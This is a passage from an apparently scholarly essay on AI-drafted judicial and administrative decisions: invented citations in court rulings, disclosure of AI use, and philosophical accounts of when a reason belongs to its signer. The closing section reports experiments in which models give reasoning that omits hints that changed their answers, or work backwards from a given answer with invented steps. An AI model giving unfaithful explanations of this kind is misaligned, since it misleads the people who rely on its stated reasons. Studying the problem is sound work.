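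The prompts did not become known in either the Chubut or the Quebec case. The Esquel judges listed at length what they did not know about the trial judge's request, and annulled the conviction without recording any explanation from him. A short explanation might have changed the outcome. If he had pasted in two paragraphs of his own and asked for plainer wording, the case would have been close to case A, with careless proofreading. If he had asked the program how to dispose of the defence's objections, Estefanía's suspicion would have been right.

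### Rulings on false content

Most courts that have dealt with AI in other people's decisions did so because of invented citations, and most of their rulings leave open who did the reasoning. In Johannesburg, an acting judge, Themba Khaba, decided a dispute between parents about where their children should go to school. Broughton (2026) reports in *Acting judge told to explain possible AI ‘hallucinations’ in judgment* that his judgment contained at least 11 fictitious or inaccurate citations. In *FJL v TGO* (2026), three judges still dismissed the appeal because his findings were correct.

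One of the judges, Ingrid Opperman, wrote a separate judgment about the citations and referred Khaba to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers. Acting judges are not clearly subject to the body that disciplines permanent ones. According to Polity's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Judicial decision-making* (2026), she emphasised that human oversight and independent judicial reasoning must remain central wherever courts use AI.

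The false authorities led to annulment in Quebec but did not overturn the Johannesburg decision, mostly because the reviewing courts had different powers. Appeal judges can usually uphold a correct result on better grounds, so the parents in Johannesburg got an answer from three judges who had considered the matter. In Quebec, Sheehan could not re-decide the care home's claim. He could only annul the award or let it stand, and if he had let it stand, the home would have lost on reasoning that perhaps nobody had done.

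South Africa's Labour Court faced the problem again in October 2026. Menzi Fakude, a commissioner at the state body that arbitrates workplace disputes, had ruled that six dismissed Post Office workers could take their claims to arbitration. The Post Office was in business rescue, a procedure that protects a failing company from legal proceedings while it tries to recover. Fakude cited a Constitutional Court judgment as decisive. *Labour Court slams CCMA commissioner for relying on AI hallucination* (Broughton, 2026) reports that the judgment did not exist and that the reference belonged to a case about immigration and spousal visas.

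Acting Judge Sean Snyman halted the arbitration and called the ruling a "nullity". His legal ground was that business rescue barred the claims, not that the ruling cited an invented judgment, so the same objection would have applied if a commissioner had made the mistake without AI. A full review of Fakude's ruling was still to come. Snyman did not object to arbitrators doing research with AI, but he required them to check that a judgment exists and then read it themselves to see whether the court decided what the program reports.

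In July 2026 another Labour Court judge stopped a municipality's disciplinary hearing against three employees until a court could review two of the chairperson's rulings. The judge had found preliminary evidence that the chairperson relied on invented authorities (Moyo, 2026, *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts*).

Indian courts have also dealt mainly with false content. In *KMG Wires* (2025) the Bombay High Court set aside a tax assessment in which the officer had relied on three non-existent judgments, and it warned officials to verify AI output before using it. In January 2026 the Andhra Pradesh High Court let a trial judge's order stand although it cited four invented cases, because the High Court thought the judge had applied the correct law. The Supreme Court of India took up the matter the next month and declared that deciding a case on fake judgments would be misconduct and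 not merely an error.

In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew faulty orders that their staff had drafted with AI. Both later told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that the drafts had gone out without the usual review in their chambers. That is an admission about authorship, or close to one, because each judge had put his name to reasons he had not properly checked. Yet they withdrew the orders only because lawyers had spotted the false statements. Had the drafts been accurate, both orders would have remained in force despite the same lack of review.

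False content and false authorship therefore need separate treatment, even when one is evidence of the other. An invented citation is false whoever wrote it, and anyone with access to a legal database can check it. It does not prove that the judge used AI, because, as Daly points out, judges may copy from the parties' submissions, including cases invented by a lawyer's chatbot. False authorship itself leaves no error to find. When Estefanía searched for precedents before writing her opinion in the Esquel case, she found courts in several countries rebuking lawyers for invented citations, and Neals's correction, but no earlier ruling about a judge who had used a program to develop the reasons for a decision.

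### Disclosure, consent and the order of events

Some judges have voluntarily disclosed their use of AI. In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), Christopher McNall, a British tax tribunal judge, decided a dispute about which documents the tax authority had to hand over. He stated in his decision that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the papers, had checked the summaries and had not used AI for legal research. He thought the dispute suitable for AI use because he was deciding it without a hearing and did not have to judge anyone's honesty. His main test was whether a fair reading of the decision would show that the judge had brought independent judgment to it. That test examines the finished text, although he had also volunteered evidence of how he produced it.

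South African judges have used AI for smaller tasks. Mawson (2026), in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*, mentions one who had ChatGPT reconcile a set of car payments. The parties can redo that kind of calculation from the same records, so judging the finished text is enough.

In a Colombian case, the mother of a boy with autism wanted his health insurer to stop charging part of the cost of his therapy. The judge ruled for her and included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers at the end of the judgment. Colombia's Constitutional Court chose the case for review because of this and, unlike the Esquel judges, asked the judge to explain himself. He insisted that he had reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT. In its ruling T-323 of 2024, the court accepted this and found that he had not delegated the decision.

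Giammalva Bonfigli objects that nobody can verify such a statement, and that requiring judges to decide before consulting AI encourages them to claim they did. Another weakness is that Case B satisfies the rule, because the official dismisses the appeal before asking for grounds, while Case C fails it, even though the official checks the proposal against the file and might still reject it. Courts that distrust after-the-fact reasons would prefer Case C to Case B. The Colombian rule makes sense as protection against judges who let a program choose the result, but not against those who let it find the justification.

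In arbitration, whether an assistant may draft the award can depend on what the parties agreed. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls that in 1999, as a trainee lawyer, he wrote the first draft of an award for the arbitrator he was assisting. The arbitrator had explained his views and how to structure the award, and he edited the draft substantially. The losing company discovered this from the fee note and complained that the arbitrator had delegated his decision to a clerk. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work, which could include drafting under the arbitrator's direction.

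By the same reasoning, parties could agree to let an arbitrator draft with a model, which would probably make many disputes about small sums cheaper. Such an agreement presumably would not cover an arbitrator who signs the draft without reading it. A person appealing against the loss of a benefit, however, never agrees to the use of a model.

A party who suspects that AI wrote a decision has little evidence unless the decision-maker discloses it or makes a revealing mistake. John LaPaglia lost an arbitration against Valve, the company behind the online game shop Steam, and in April 2025 he asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. He alleged in *LaPaglia v. Valve* that the arbitrator had handed his role to AI. His lawyers pointed out that the arbitrator had issued a long award soon after the last briefs, had talked of a trip he wanted to take and had told a story about using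 ChatGPT to write a short article. They added that the award contained facts that nobody had put in evidence, and that ChatGPT had classified a paragraph of it as AI-written.

Only the stray facts deserve much weight. A diligent arbitrator may also produce an award quickly, and a chatbot's opinion about who wrote a paragraph is close to worthless as evidence. But it is hard to blame the lawyers for collecting what they can, because a losing party has no right to see better evidence.

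### What a court can learn from the text

The argument for a text test is strongest where the parties can check the reasons themselves. They have the judgment and can attack any sentence in it, and appeal judges are trained to assess it. If point IV of the Esquel judgment had contained a correct and complete answer to the defence, a new trial would have put a heavy burden on the accused, the witnesses and the victims without obviously giving any of them a better answer. Under a text test, courts also treat a program's draft like a clerk's, and judges who did their work don't have to prove it.

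Pasquale, among others, objects that a program only predicts words. Giammalva Bonfigli replies that what matters is whether the person who signs takes responsibility for the reasoning and can defend it. He thinks a program's lack of understanding matters because it makes errors more likely and harder for the judge to notice. The dispute then becomes a practical one about whether anyone can tell that the judge checked the draft.

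The text used to be fairly good evidence that the decision-maker had considered a party's argument, because it was difficult to write a reasoned answer without doing so. In case D the letter is as good as in case C, and a court that reads only the letter will uphold both. Crude mistakes exposed the arbitrator in Quebec, and better programs make fewer of them. Judges who rely on the text alone will probably catch fewer and fewer unread decisions, even if the number of such decisions grows.

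The text is also a poor guide when the decision depends on something that is not in the file. A program given a transcript can write, as a judge might, that a witness hesitated and contradicted himself, even if no one noticed a hesitation. An appeal court normally defers to the trial judge on such observations because he was in the room. McNall's remark that he had no one's honesty to judge therefore marks a sensible limit.

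Text and process are also hard to separate. The Esquel judges learned about the chatbot by reading the judgment, and Sheehan learned about the arbitrator's methods by reading footnotes. Chubut's highest court classed the stray line as part of how the judge had worked. One could equally call it a defect in the reasons, since a reader who finds a program's message above the answer to his objection has some cause to doubt whether the answer is the judge's. A test based on the text seems hard to defend if it excludes the one sentence that casts doubt on the rest.

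### What a court can learn from the process

People who prefer a process test start from the personal nature of the duty. An accused person is entitled to a particular kind of judge, and the parties to an arbitration have picked a particular arbitrator. If that judge or arbitrator did not decide, the accused or the parties did not get what they were entitled to, however good the text is. Sheehan quoted the American law professor Richard Re on this point. Re argues that people expect the deciding court itself to supply a justification, and that it does not help if a party or an outside commentator could have supplied one.

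Dal Verme added a reason that applies especially to criminal cases. A convicted person has a right to have a second court review the first court's answer. If no judge gave the first answer, the appeal judges would be giving it themselves, and nobody would review theirs. That is why the chamber refused to examine the two objections and correct the judgment on the spot. The argument is serious, but it assumes that point IV was not the trial judge's answer, which the chamber could not establish.

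The practical objection to a process test is that it depends on judges making slips, as Estefanía admitted about the stray line. Giammalva Bonfigli observes that an absence of traces shows only that the judge was tidy. A judge who delegates everything and proofreads for telltale phrases is safe, while a judge who discloses a minor use, as McNall did, gives the losing party something to complain about. If courts annul decisions whenever they learn that AI was used and cannot reconstruct its role, careful judges will learn not to disclose it.

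He suggests that courts should stop relying on chance. A judge would keep a record of the program, the questions and the answers, check the content, tell the parties, and declare that the reasoning is now the judge's own. The declaration would make the judge responsible if the checking turned out to be inadequate, though he does not claim it would prove anything about what the judge did.

With a record, the Esquel judges could have answered most of their questions in minutes. A record would also expose judges in a new way, because a losing party could use it to present ordinary doubt as bias. Judges who use a program conscientiously will ask it for the best case on each side, try out conclusions they later abandon and ask questions they would be embarrassed to see quoted. A sealed record, which a court opens only if the decision itself gives cause for suspicion, would combine Giammalva Bonfigli's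 proposal with Daly's. But a good draft in case D would give no cause for suspicion, so nobody would open the record.

Random checks by a supervisor might find case D, but deliberative secrecy exists to prevent supervisors from reading judges' notes at random. This objection is weaker for officials. A benefits office can inspect its own staff's work, and the law of many countries already lets courts examine how an official reached a decision, as judges did with the NEH grants and the two Australian visas. The Chubut court's reasoning should not be extended to the official in the five cases, whose independence does not need the same protection.

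Even a complete log of her work would help much less with cases B and E than with C and D. In both B and E, it might contain the same request for grounds to dismiss and the same reply about the date on the doctor's note. The cases differ in that she disbelieved the man in E, but the log wouldn't show this because she never typed it.

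## What makes a reason one's own

Cases B and E differ in the official's attitude towards the date on the doctor's note when she signed, and no log can record that attitude. Philosophers have long argued about what makes a wish, an attitude or a reason a person's own, mostly without officials or computers in mind. Their work suggests several conditions for ownership of a reason, meaning the relation that makes the reason a person's own. (Katja Langenbucher, a scholar of company law, uses "ownership" in a related sense for directors' judgments.) Each condition gives an odd result in at least one of the five cases.

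### What signing makes her

In the essay "Footing" (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman split the idea of a speaker into three roles. The animator utters the words. The author chooses the words and the sentiments they express. The principal is the party whose position the words state and who is committed to them. In conversation one person usually fills all three roles. But when an ambassador reads out a protest that a desk officer wrote, the ambassador is the animator, the desk officer is the author and the government is the principal.

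The official who signs the letter is its principal in all five cases. In case A she is also its co-author, since she chose the ground and the model chose the words. In B the model supplied the ground too, and in C and D it also proposed the result. She can therefore sign a letter she didn't write, and neither her signature nor the model's drafting settles an argument about it. In the Crinions' dispute, the trial judge was the principal of a judgment written almost entirely by the broker's barrister.

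Goffman thought of the principal as someone who is committed to the words and whose beliefs they express. A signature settles who is committed to a reason, but not whether the reason was the signer's own. In case E, the letter binds the official but misstates why she dismissed the appeal. Goffman also noticed that principals often speak for an office, saying "we" instead of "I". The man's letter begins "We dismissed your appeal", and it will still bind the department after she has retired.

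### Thinking of it, and agreeing with it

A reason can be a decision-maker's own even if someone else thought of it, since people get most of their reasons from others. If a barrister persuades a judge of a reason, it is as much the judge's own as one she thought of herself. The simplest condition would be that the decision-maker thought of the reason herself, but only case A would meet it. Thinking of a reason is also not enough to make it her own. If the official in case E had spotted the date herself and used it to hide her real ground, it would still not have been her reason for dismissing the appeal.

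Suppose the official reads the file, notices the wrong week, and only then opens the draft and finds that the model has picked the same ground. The reason is plainly hers, even though the model wrote every word of the letter, because she would have had it without the draft. If she opened the draft first, she should be warier of calling the reason her own. An answer tends to look obvious once one has seen it, so she may be wrong to think "I would have noticed that." A note of her reason, written before she opened the draft, would settle the matter for both her and a reviewer.

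A looser condition is that the official endorses the reason. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), described an addict who craves a drug and also wants to resist the craving. Frankfurt thought the wish to resist was more truly the addict's own, because it was the one the addict wanted to act on. By analogy, the date becomes the official's reason when she accepts it as the ground on which she wants to decide. Cases A, B and C meet this condition, but D does not, because she cannot accept a ground she has not read.

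E is a difficult case because endorsing a reason can make it hers without making it the reason for what she did. She sincerely agrees that a note for the wrong week is a good reason to dismiss an appeal, and she would probably like to be an official who decides on such grounds. But a different reason moves her, just as Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug despite wanting not to act on his desire for it.

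Requiring endorsement also excludes too much. An official may apply a rule she thinks foolish, for instance that a note counts only if it arrives within seven days. She doesn't endorse the rule, but "your note arrived on the ninth day" is an honest account of why she refused. She accepts that the rule binds her, and that seems to be enough. Endorsement is also very easy to give. A reader who feels no urge to object to a fluent paragraph may count that as agreement, though she hasn't considered any objections.

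### Understanding why it counts

A stricter condition is that the decision-maker understands why the reason supports the result. In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. In one of her examples, Eleanor learns from a trustworthy friend that eating meat is wrong, and believes it without thinking further. Hills allows that Eleanor may well know that it is wrong, but says she doesn't understand why. Hills treats understanding as the ability to follow an explanation, give one in one's own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar case where the details differ.

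A person who can only recite a reason lacks the last of these abilities. A trainee might memorise the model's paragraph on why a doctor's note must cover the day of the interview, and believe every word. But when asked whether a note for the whole month would do, or one saying that the man was too ill to travel "until further notice", she repeats the paragraph. She has endorsed the reason, and a court that read only her letter would find nothing missing. But she has not grasped it, and the next claimant with an unusual note will suffer because she cannot apply it to his case.

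Requiring understanding rules out case D, and also the version of C in which she checks the date without seeing what it proves. It doesn't rule out E, because an official who dislikes the man can still understand the rule about notes.

Requiring decision-makers to understand their reasons still allows them to rely on a better judge. An official who can't read an X-ray may accept a specialist's opinion that the claimant could have travelled that day. She doesn't understand why the scan shows this, and isn't expected to, but she does understand why a specialist's opinion counts, and that is the reason she acts on. Her letter would describe the decision accurately if it said "the specialist found that you could travel", but if it explained the state of the claimant's spine in the department's own voice, it would give reasons that only the specialist has.

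The same point applies to the official in case D, who signs whatever the model proposes because it has a good record. Her own reason is that a reliable program recommended dismissal. Giving that reason in the letter would be honest, but the letter would be as inadequate as the bare refusal in Zußner and Wang's kiosk example. The reason about the date would satisfy the law, but it isn't her reason.

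Deference is more contentious on moral questions. Hills thinks there is something wrong with settling them on someone else's word, because a good person aims to act for the reasons that make an act right, and someone who merely defers does not see those reasons. She distinguishes deferring from taking advice, which means using another person's view to improve one's own thinking, and she accepts that people with unreliable judgment may do better to defer. Others, such as Paulina Sliwa, defend moral testimony more strongly. Someone who knows she is biased and asks a wiser friend what to do seems to be behaving well.

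A benefit appeal mixes these kinds of question. Nobody minds if the official takes the date from a colleague who has read the note, or the meaning of a regulation from a lawyer. Whether to overlook one missed interview by a man with a clean record is closer to the kind of question Hills discusses, and the law gave that choice to the official. If she knows that she is harsh towards people who seem evasive, she might be right to follow a fairer colleague, and the man would probably be better off. But then that colleague ought to decide the case. The law in most places does not allow a model to decide it, even a fairer one, and her signature under the model's view of what leniency requires would conceal that the model had exercised the discretion.

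### Deciding otherwise if the reason failed

None of these conditions reliably catches case E, because they all concern what she thinks of the reason, and she thinks well of it. We have to ask what effect the reason had. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an act when it comes from a process, or "mechanism", that is their own and responds to reasons. Through this mechanism, the person must recognise reasons in a regular pattern that others can understand, and there must be at least one possible situation in which it would lead them to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

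They were explaining responsibility for acts, but the idea also applies to reasons. The date is the official's reason if her way of deciding would have detected a correct date and she would then, other things being equal, have allowed the appeal. Engineers and ethicists who want people to keep control of automated systems use a similar test. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) say in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a system tracks a reason if and only if it would behave differently if the reason were different.

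The *Mt. Healthy* question is whether the date would have been enough for the official if she had believed the man. This is a better test of whether the date was one of her reasons than the more obvious question of whether she would have allowed the appeal if the note had covered the right week. The official in case E would not have allowed it, since she would still have thought the man was lying. But the same is true of an official who disbelieves him and is also strict about dates, so that either ground would have been enough for her, and the date was one of that official's reasons. The *Mt. Healthy* question distinguishes the two officials because, if they had believed the man, the strict one would still have dismissed his appeal over the date, whereas the official in E would probably have telephoned the surgery.

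The question also has to be about her, not the outcome. Suppose her manager has secretly arranged for any appeal she allows to go to a colleague who will dismiss it. She dismisses the man's appeal because of the date. He would have lost whatever she did, but the reason is still her own. Fischer and Ravizza built their theory around cases of this kind, which Frankfurt had made famous. They consider only the mechanism that actually operated, so the manager's unused plan doesn't affect the answer.

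Case D is harder for them. If the note had covered the right week, the model would probably have recommended allowing the appeal, and she would have signed that too. Her decisions follow the evidence about dates at least as closely in D as in C, so both cases pass a test of responsiveness alone. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the person's own, meaning that evidence about how it works has led her to see herself as its source and as someone others may fairly blame or praise for its results. An official who had tested the model on old appeals and chosen to rely on it could perhaps take responsibility in this way for a mechanism that consists of a model and a habit of signing. She would then own the practice of relying on the model, and could defend it much as Samaha defends some rubber-stamping, but the date would still have played no part in her thinking. Critics have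 long complained that the theory has no settled way to tell where one mechanism ends and another begins, and the complaint is more pressing when an official uses a drafting tool.

Tracking can also get the details right and miss the larger point. Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which concern the act at hand, from distal ones, such as plans, values and the commitments of a role. A self-driving car may brake and merge for good immediate reasons and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A benefits office might rely on a tool that never misreads a date but takes no account of the interviews' purpose, which is to help people find work. The tool could then recommend dismissal for a man who missed his interview because he was starting a job. An official who adopts its reasons one at a time could find each of them sound.

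Nobody can observe what an official would have done in a single appeal, but a pattern starts to show over a few hundred. The record can show whether she has ever rejected a draft because its ground was false, and whether she changed the result or asked for another ground when a draft's ground turned out to be weak. The government's failure to name a grant that Fox spared despite ChatGPT's label is evidence of this sort.

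### Being able to answer for it

The remaining condition concerns what others may ask of her. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that people are responsible for attitudes that depend on their judgment about reasons, and that it makes sense to ask them to defend those attitudes. It is reasonable to ask a colleague why he resents you, but not to ask him to justify being hungry. Angela Smith, in "Responsibility for Attitudes" (2005), extends this to things nobody chooses, such as forgetting a close friend's birthday. The friend may fairly ask for an explanation, because what we notice and remember reflects what we care about. By the same reasoning, the official who misses the job centre's letter in case C cannot excuse herself by saying that she never decided to ignore it.

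Pamela Hieronymi argues that the demand is fair because to believe or intend something is to have settled a question for oneself, so one can be asked for the considerations one took to bear on that question. She distinguishes these from considerations that show only that the attitude would be useful to have. If someone offers you money to believe that it will rain, the offer gives you a reason to want the belief but has no bearing on whether it will rain.

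This gives the clearest account of what goes wrong in case E. The official decided both whether to dismiss the appeal and what to put in the letter. She dismissed the appeal because she thought the man was lying, but she cited the date because it was easier to defend before a judge. The letter therefore presents the date as her reason for the dismissal, though she chose it only for the letter. In case D she decided only whether to sign, and she may have signed because the model is usually right or because it was ten to five.

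Answerability has two parts, and one can hold without the other. It must be fitting to ask a person to defend the decision, and she must be able to defend it. An official's job alone makes it fitting to ask her. Baum and colleagues argue for a strict form of this first part, in which whoever sets an AI system to work must answer for what it does regardless of fault, because they had the chance to take precautions beforehand. That seems a sound rule for deciding whom the man should be able to question. But it doesn't settle whether the reasons were hers, and an official in case D who has to face him will have nothing to tell him until she reads the file.

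She could then read it in the hour before the hearing and defend the date as fluently as if it had guided her from the start, so the second part can be met by reasons that played no role in her decision. Barristers routinely defend reasons that may never have moved their client, and Fox may have done no more than this when defending ChatGPT's labels under questioning. Being able to answer for a reason tells us something about ownership only if the official had that ability when she signed. An answer given later is only evidence that she had it, and that evidence weakens as she has more time and opportunity to prepare.

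Requiring decision-makers to be able to explain their reasons when questioned also excludes people it should not. Some experienced officials handle every variation of a problem correctly but struggle to explain why when a lawyer asks. The reasons are theirs by Fischer and Ravizza's test, because their decisions change when the facts do. They only have trouble putting the reasons into words, and a model can help with that. If such an official dictates a clumsy note and the model turns it into three clear paragraphs that she recognises as what she meant, she is better able to answer for the decision.

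### A panel that agrees only on the result

These conditions all assume a single decision-maker, but many appeals go to a panel. Suppose the man's appeal can succeed only if he was too ill to attend and had a good excuse for not telephoning the office that day. The first member thinks he was not ill, but accepts that a sick man with no phone credit would have had an excuse. The second thinks he was ill but should have borrowed a phone. The third accepts both points. The panel dismisses the appeal by two votes to one, even though two of its three members believe he was ill and two accept his excuse for not telephoning. The legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern in courts with several judges.

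If the chair gives a model the file and the result, it will probably write that the evidence of illness was insufficient or that he should have telephoned. Either way, the letter states a ground that two of the three members reject, so the reason is one member's and not the panel's.

Members of a panel can agree on a text without agreeing with every thought in it. *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk*, a comment on who should get credit for legal writing, describes an opinion signed by one of three judges as an institutional message. It may be closer to that judge's view than to the others', but they can go along with it, and it matters little if a clerk wrote all of it. This works because the other judges read the draft and can object. Our first and second members could not both go along with either ground, and in the old way of working they would have found this out when the chair circulated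 a draft and one of them sent it back. They are less likely to find out if everyone approves a quick, confidently worded draft by email. A panel could also use a model to reveal the disagreement, for instance by giving it each member's notes and asking whether a majority supports any one ground.

The panel could honestly write that its members dismissed the appeal for different reasons. The man would learn that most of them had accepted each half of his case, and he would certainly appeal again. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a group that wants others to treat it as a single reasoning agent must keep its decisions consistent with the reasons it has accepted, even when most members would prefer another result. On this view, the panel would have to vote on the two questions separately and allow the appeal, which only the third member wanted. Individual members would then sign some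 reasons they do not hold, much like the official who applies a seven-day rule she dislikes. The panel's reasons would be its own in the sense that its decisions must be consistent with them.

### Reasons that come with public power

Someone selling a car can usually give borrowed or half-true reasons without wronging anyone much, but an official's reasons justify the use of state power over somebody who cannot go elsewhere. Scholars disagree about whether this calls for more than the conditions above. In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that giving people adequate reasons is part of respecting them as agents, and that decisions based on predictions nobody can understand fall short of that ideal. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* responds to a line of criticism that Sarid and Ben-Zvi share. It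 agrees that a legal decision needs a normative justification rather than a causal account of how it was made, but argues that a machine can lack motives and still supply that justification.

Pasquale understands accountability as giving a narrative account of how and why an official acted, and argues that in many cases a person must articulate the reasons in response to the applicant's arguments. He draws on Justice Kiefel's judgment in *Tickner*, which required the minister to "appreciate who is making" the representations. A model given a long description of a claimant can produce the words of someone who appreciates her situation, but Pasquale calls this a simulation of appreciation.

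He does accept automated decisions where the matter is simple and the stakes are low, though he thinks such cases are fairly rare. A driver filmed by a camera passing a red light doesn't need lengthy reasons for the ticket, and a person applying online for a sport fishing licence can wait until an appeal for a human being to consider the case.

Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, imagine an agency that scores each benefits claim by how closely its wording resembles that of past successful claims. Such a score may be accurate, but nobody can say in ordinary language why a claim received it, so the agency has a language model write an explanation in the style of earlier rulings. The explanation would fit the outcome but would have played no part in reaching it. Pasquale and Malgieri concede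 that developers might one day deal with fabricated facts and bias, but say the lack of authenticity would remain "an insuperable normative hurdle".

Pasquale and Malgieri would nevertheless let the scoring system grant claims. In a study of US disability insurance applications from 1998, about 36 per cent of roughly a million claims succeeded at first and 59 per cent in the end, which suggests that more than 200,000 people waited, some of them for years, for money they were due. Pasquale and Malgieri regard this as an emergency that justifies paying the claimants who most obviously qualify without written reasons. But they say automation should never deny a claim that is at least minimally plausible. On their view, a program could allow the man's appeal, but only a person could dismiss it.

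Their argument is strongest against the arrangement they describe, in which one system decides and another explains. The second system has no access to what led the first to its decision, so its explanation is a guess written in official language. In cases A to C, an official stands between the model and the letter, and she can herself hold the reason the letter states. Two other writers make a similar case against replacing judges altogether. Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a program that accurately predicted a good judge's rulings would rely on correlations between patterns in legal texts, and so would lack the kind of rationale a valid judgment needs. Paar (2026), in *404 Justice Not Found*, argues that AI falls short of reasoned justification in kind, not just in degree. Neither argument shows that a person fails to make a model's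 reason her own if she reads it, understands it and would give it up if it were false.

Pasquale's objection about authenticity is meant to apply however good the drafts are, so better drafts would not be evidence against it. Other parts of his case can be tested. He and Malgieri share Dooling's worry that judges who are given a ready-made draft will miss the second thoughts that writing brings. This worry would be much weaker if officials who examined a draft alongside the best opposing argument gave up their first view as often as officials who wrote the reasons themselves. He also predicts that fully automated administration will alienate people. It would be evidence against this if claimants who knew how their letters were produced felt no less fairly treated. Finally, if most benefit appeals depend on a single fact that anyone can check, his exception for simple cases would apply much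 more widely than he expects, although the stakes in these appeals are high because claimants can lose their income.

Daly is more hopeful. On the blog Administrative Law Matters, he suggests that a model can help tribunals give reasons that are more justified, transparent and intelligible than their members could write unaided. In a paper summarised in the blog's *New Paper* (2024), he lists possible uses in order of audacity, from improving a tribunal's website through assigning and sorting files to drafting decisions and, conceivably, making them. He argues that tribunals are a natural place to experiment because legislatures set them up to decide disputes more efficiently than courts. His condition for now is that the appointed person decides. He warned from the start that a lazy decision-maker might let the model decide instead, and saw the Quebec arbitrator as an example.

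He added a postscript to his post on that case, saying he had asked Claude to comment on the draft and quoting its verdict that nothing needed significant reworking. The post is still his, and it would have been his even if Claude had found a flaw in the argument and he had fixed it, provided he saw the flaw once Claude pointed it out.

For Daly, invented sources in a decision can be a reason to look at the prompts, but prompts could also count against his general view. If the prompts from an ordinary month at a tribunal mostly asked what the result should be, or asked for grounds to fit a result, then the lazy decision-maker he warns about would be the typical user. His other claim, that the reasons improve, needs a comparison. Judges could grade decisions drafted with and without a model on whether the losing party would understand them and whether they match the file. But a grader would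 find case E excellent on both measures. The decision-maker in E decided the appeal herself and the model gave her a better ground, so E meets Daly's stated condition, and nothing in the decision would show a court that anything was wrong.

A third position places the duty to defend a decision's reasoning on the institution. Cofone writes in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that AI does not relieve courts and agencies of this duty, but can make it harder to fulfil. For most of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. The program gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. Civil servants reviewed the flagged claims but had no information about why the program had flagged them. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

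The people in this process had the power to disagree, but they could not have defended the suspicion to a parent who asked about it. A language model might have made this harder to see. It could have explained a family's suspicious status with a sensible paragraph about missing receipts while the score depended partly on nationality, which is the arrangement Pasquale and Malgieri fear.

Cofone's earlier *AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2021) argues that software takes over tasks but never the role of the person who judges. If a program does everything an adjudicator used to do, the decision moves to whoever designed, chose and supervised it. Cofone holds that a human always decides, "even when the human decides to neglect her role". On this view, the official in case D did decide the appeal, and decided it badly. The view also rules out the Australian Taxation Office's argument in *Pintarich*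 that nobody had made a decision. But it identifies who is responsible for a decision without settling whether the reasons are that person's own. Cofone himself worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which can leave a person responsible for a decision whose reasons are not her own.

Evidence against Cofone would have to show that an institution can treat people properly while relying on inferences it cannot defend. A supporter of scoring might point to a program that leads to a tenth as many false accusations against families as human inspectors make, for reasons no one can state. Cofone would probably reply that a falsely accused family still could not contest the accusation, so the better test would be whether such families clear their names as quickly under the program as under the inspectors. Another objection is that human inspectors cannot always defend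 their inferences either. An official who thinks a man "seemed evasive" may have little to add when asked how she could tell.

In case E, the department could defend the date on the note in any court. But the date was not the official's reason for the decision, and the department cannot defend the actual reasoning because the official has told nobody what it was. If Cofone's duty covers only the inferences an institution states, the department has satisfied it. If the duty covers the inferences its officials act on, the department has to find out what those are, and a well-drafted letter makes that harder.

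## What experiments show about models' explanations and the people who check them

Pasquale and Malgieri object to agencies using one system to decide a claim and another to explain the decision. A single model that does both jobs could have the same defect if the reason it writes has little to do with what produced its recommendation. Dooling's argument depends on the idea that people who receive a finished draft tend not to notice where its reasons fail. Researchers have tested for both problems, mostly with exam questions, students and paid volunteers.

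### Whether a model's stated reason produced its answer

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's explanation reflects what produced its output. It is separate from the explanation's quality, since a model may accurately describe how it misapplied a rule, or write an excellent argument that had no effect on its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness into four conditions. The considerations in the explanation must have made a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning as written, and the explanation must leave out nothing critical. The reasoning should also be sound, although they do not insist on this, because a model can describe bad reasoning accurately.

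Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing something that ought not to matter. For the man's appeal, they could give a model the same file twice, adding to the second copy a line from a manager saying that the office expects to dismiss the appeal. If the recommendation changes to dismissal and the explanation discusses only the doctor's note, the explanation has left out the manager's line, which changed the recommendation.

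In an influential early test in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often picked that position on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed reasoning for it that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude's written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the final answer changed. The effect varied greatly between tasks.

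Those models are out of date, and developers now train models to reason at length before they answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints at an answer into exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 per cent. The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a rationale that looks thorough is not more likely to be faithful. Barez and colleagues describe another experiment, in which a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out several steps that arrived at 4. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it had worked backwards from 4, inventing an intermediate value that would lead to it. A model does much the same in case B, when an official gives it the outcome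 and asks for grounds.

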